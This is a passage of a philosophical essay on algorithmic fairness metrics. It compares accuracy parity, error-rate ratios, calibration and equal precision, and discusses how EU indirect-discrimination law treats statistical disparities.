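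| Model | Accuracy, group 1 | Accuracy, group 2 | Gap | Shortfall from the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 0 and 0 points |
| **Y** | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 15 and 0 points |

Model X violates accuracy parity even though it does as well as possible for everyone, while model Y satisfies parity but serves group 1 worse than it could. If the developer of model Y neglected group 1, that group's members have a complaint that comparing accuracies would not reveal.

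Engelmann and colleagues propose replacing equal performance with "Relative Realised" parity. The name suggests that it compares the performance a model achieves for each group with some standard of what the model could achieve, like the shortfalls in the table. Any such measure has the same weakness as the minimax methods that use excess loss, because nobody knows the best achievable performance for each group. Even if a model does as well as possible with its inputs, people can still object that the developer chose inputs that are less informative about them.

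### Equally accurate systems that are unfair

Accuracy parity is also too weak to guarantee fairness. Suppose a city has 100,000 residents from an ethnic minority and 400,000 other residents, and it installs face-recognition cameras mainly in the districts where the minority lives. The software identifies people correctly 99% of the time in every ethnic group.

| | Minority | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
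| **Identifications per month** | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| **Accuracy** | 99% | 99% |
| **Wrong identifications per month** | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| **Wrong identifications per 1,000 residents** | 90 | 2.5 |

A member of the minority is 36 times as likely as another resident to be wrongly identified, because accuracy is measured per prediction and the city makes far more predictions about the minority. Perfect software would remove these errors but not the main objection. If the purpose is to monitor one ethnic group, greater accuracy makes the surveillance more effective.

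Hedden would say that the algorithm may be fair while its use is not. A government might then remedy the unfairness without changing the algorithm, by changing what it does with the predictions or the social conditions that produced the differences. Hedden compares this to a city that charges drivers to enter the centre at rush hour. The charge burdens poorer drivers most, but the city can keep it simple and cut their taxes instead of adding exemptions. Hedden concedes that such separate remedies are sometimes politically impossible, and that there may then be good reason to modify or abandon an algorithm that is fair in itself.

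Even if we distinguish software from its use, equal accuracy isn't enough to make a practice fair. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026), the philosopher Wilfried Hinsch separates questions that a single number cannot answer together: whether people are treated equally, whether the purpose is legitimate, whether the burden on each individual is proportionate, and whether the results fit a just distribution of benefits and burdens in society. The camera system fails the test of legitimate purpose, whatever its accuracy.

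A program can also be equally accurate for two groups but make more demeaning errors about one of them. For example, a program that describes people in photographs with one word might be right for 900 of 1,000 pictures from each of two ethnic groups. In the first group, 98 of the 100 wrong descriptions are harmless, such as "teacher" for a nurse, and two are demeaning, such as "criminal". In the second group, 70 are harmless and 30 are demeaning. Accuracy is 90% for both groups, but demeaning descriptions are 15 times as common in the second. Testing a different task, such as whether the program recognises women and men equally well in both groups, would not reveal this either. An auditor has to count the demeaning descriptions separately.

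### Equal error ratios

Several authors think that another criterion expresses fairness better. Hellman distinguishes belief from action. A doctor can use the precision of a positive result to judge how strongly to believe that a patient is ill, but deciding what to do also requires weighing the consequences of being wrong. For example, a doctor may treat a baby for rabies after a bat is found in the house, even though infection is very unlikely, because untreated rabies is fatal. Since questions of fairness usually concern how we treat people, Hellman argues that they depend more on the types of error than on predictive values.

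Hellman's measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which she thinks should be the same for each group. The best argument for it comes from criminal trials. If jurors could convict Black defendants when guilt was more likely than not, but needed proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants, everyone would recognise this as racial discrimination. The lower standard would also produce more wrongful convictions for each wrongful acquittal. Hellman therefore reasons that a difference in the ratio may mean that a system applies different standards to different groups.

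She illustrates the measure with a medical test for two groups of 100 people, the Greens and the Blues. These percentages come from her counts:

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| **Ill people** | 66% | 38% |
| **Accuracy** | 74% | 73% |
| **Precision of positive results** | 75% | 76% |
| **Precision of negative results** | 70% | 72% |
| **False positive rate** | 59% | 8% |
| **False negative rate** | 9% | 58% |
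| **Ratio of false positive to false negative rate** | 6.5 | 0.14 |

Accuracy and precision are almost equal, yet the test misses 58% of the ill Blues and only 9% of the ill Greens.

Hellman does not claim that unequal ratios are always unfair, since they can arise when a test applies one standard to two groups with different base rates, as this one may do. In her view, they create a duty to investigate whether the data are biased and whether the system compounds an earlier injustice. For example, if bad schools led many Black people to leave education early, an algorithm that treats leaving early as a sign of risk harms them again. Hellman's preferred remedy is to improve overall accuracy, which may require using race to decide which other facts are informative about each person.

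The ratio of false positive to false negative rates would be incomplete as a test of fairness, because it can be the same in two groups even when the system is much less accurate for one of them. Suppose the false positive and false negative rates are 2% and 1% in one group, and 40% and 20% in another. The ratio is 2 in both, but if half of each group is positive, accuracy is 98.5% in the first group and 70% in the second.

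### Calibration and equal predictive values

The philosopher Robert Long defends calibration, which requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long 2020) gives the example of a caving trip whose organisers must exclude people over six feet tall, because the caves are dangerous for them. The organisers know only the length of each person's stride. A stride of 160 means an 80% chance of being too tall, for women and men alike, and the organisers exclude everyone with a stride at least that long. Men are taller on average, so the organisers exclude more of them, including more who are short enough for the caves. The false positive rate, which is the share of short-enough people who are excluded, might be 20% for women (20 of 100) and 50% for men (40 of 80).

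To equalise these rates, the organisers would have to exclude some women while admitting men with the same stride, although both are equally likely to be too tall. Long considers this unfair. On this view, a fair procedure sets a threshold that gives proper weight to the interests of everyone who risks a wrong decision. The same reasoning counts against equalising accuracy by using different thresholds for people whose scores mean the same thing.

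Hinsch defends a related but stricter criterion, equal precision for both positive and negative predictions. A bank does not know who will repay, so it cannot work out an applicant's risk of a wrong refusal from an error rate calculated only among people who do repay. Precision uses what the bank does know, including the prediction. In Hellman's example, a Green has a 20% chance of a false positive before the test, but once the result is positive, the chance that it is false is 25% (20 of 80). Hinsch argues that a sound estimate of someone's risk must use all the available evidence, and that fairness requires this risk to be equal across groups.

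A person being classified may know more than the institution. Hinsch discusses an airline passenger who knows he is carrying no bomb. For him, the risk of a false alarm is the false positive rate. Hinsch replies that security staff cannot be expected to always act on what passengers know about themselves. That is true, but it only shows which number the staff should use when making a decision. An innocent passenger from a group with many false alarms can still complain that the procedure puts him at greater risk of a false alarm than other innocent people.

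The coin case also separates Hinsch's position from Long's. The scores in both rooms are calibrated, but "heads" predictions have a precision of 75% in room A and 60% in room B. If the coin algorithm is fair, neither equal precision nor equal accuracy is necessary for fairness.

Calibration also has counterexamples. In the lead-paint case, a score of 10 means a higher risk for Black homeowners than for white ones, yet Fleisher judges the system fair. In an example Fleisher takes from the philosopher Benjamin Eva, a bank scores applicants only by postcode. Black and white applicants from the same postcode default at similar rates, so the score is calibrated. But the bank chose postcodes because most Black applicants live in poorer areas, so the policy is still unfair.

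### Different criteria for different uses

Pluralists conclude that no single criterion suits every system. Their best argument is that different decisions put different interests at stake. A consumer who uses a credit score to decide whether a loan is affordable needs a score that means the same thing for everyone. An innocent defendant has a stronger interest in avoiding wrongful detention, so equal false positive rates matter more in that case. Equal accuracy is a reasonable choice when both kinds of error are about equally bad, as in gender classification for a photo album.

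Long and Hinsch each defend a single criterion of fairness, and both see a danger in accepting more than one. Long points out that if fairness requires both calibration and equal error rates, then almost every prediction about groups with different base rates is unfair, whatever the developer does. Hinsch worries about "fairness shopping", in which a company picks whichever measure its product already satisfies. Requiring the company to choose and justify its measure before testing would reduce that risk without forcing one measure on every system.

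Fleisher offers a way to use different criteria while keeping one concept of fairness. An evaluator first asks which moral principles matter in the situation and what is known about the people and institutions involved. The evaluator then works out what results a fair system would probably produce and compares them with the actual results. For example, fairness might always mean that nobody could reasonably reject how a system treats them, while the statistical signs of fairness vary from one use to another.

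### A gap as evidence of unfairness

Fleisher treats an accuracy gap as evidence that a system may be unfair, just as fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence against a suspect. The murderer might have worn gloves, and an innocent person's fingerprints might be on the weapon because it was stolen from them. Counterexamples such as the coins therefore show that other information can change how we should interpret an accuracy gap, not that such gaps are useless.

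An accuracy gap is stronger evidence of unfairness when a fair system would be less likely to produce it. Suppose 2% of carefully built face classifiers and 50% of carelessly built ones have a gap of at least 20 points on clear portraits. Finding such a gap multiplies the odds of carelessness by 25, which would raise a 50% probability to 96%. In lending, where groups differ more in how predictable they are, the figures might be 40% and 60%. The same gap would then raise the probability from 50% to only 60%.

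Further evidence can also weaken or outweigh a finding about accuracy. An accuracy gap is much weaker evidence of unfairness if a careful study shows that one group's outcomes are much harder to predict with any available information. In other cases, the accuracy finding still counts but another finding matters more, as when a system is equally accurate across groups but wrongly detains innocent members of one group far more often.

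Comparing accuracy can reveal problems that other measures miss. Fleisher describes an admissions system that selects white applicants carefully and Black applicants at random, while admitting the same proportion of each. Comparing admission rates would not reveal the careless treatment of Black applicants, but comparing accuracy could. If half the applicants in each group are suitable and the system admits half of each group, random selection will be correct for about 50% of Black applicants. If careful selection is correct for about 90% of white applicants, the gap in accuracy will be about 40 percentage points.

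If fairness requires equal accuracy, a developer can meet the requirement by levelling down, which means making predictions less accurate for the better-served group. If an accuracy gap is evidence of a problem, levelling down removes the evidence but leaves the problem in place. Fleisher calls this "news management". The developer should instead find the cause and, depending on what it is, collect better data, choose better inputs or stop using the system.

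People may have reason to reject a system even when the accuracy gap between groups has a satisfactory explanation. If predictions for one group are right only 60% of the time, members of that group might reasonably object to losing a job or a loan because of them, even if no model could do better. Hinsch separately requires that the risk of error not be too high in absolute terms, so a procedure can be unfair even when every group faces the same risk.

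### How European law treats a disparity

European Union law on indirect discrimination treats statistical differences in a similar way. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin or sex, at a particular disadvantage. The practice is lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim. Grazioso and colleagues explain that a disparity between groups does not by itself prove discrimination. But under the EU's 2000 directive on racial equality, it may be enough for a court to presume discrimination. The organisation using the system then has to prove that it did not break the rule of equal treatment.

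Suppose an employer's software wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants from the majority and 20% of qualified applicants from an ethnic minority. A rejected applicant could present these figures to a court, and if the court found them sufficient, the employer would have to justify the software or show that the figures were misleading. Overall accuracy would be less useful to the applicant because it also counts errors in which the software accepted unqualified people, which did not disadvantage those people.

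The employer might answer that the difference disappears among applicants with the same qualifications. Whether that is a good answer depends on why qualifications differ and whether the job requires them. Grazioso and colleagues warn that comparing only people who share some characteristic can conceal a disparity if that characteristic is a proxy for the protected one. A court has to judge whether the employer's answer is good, and no statistical criterion can settle that in advance. The legal definition also covers practices that would cause a disadvantage but have not yet done so, so an organisation can look for indirect discrimination before putting a system into use.
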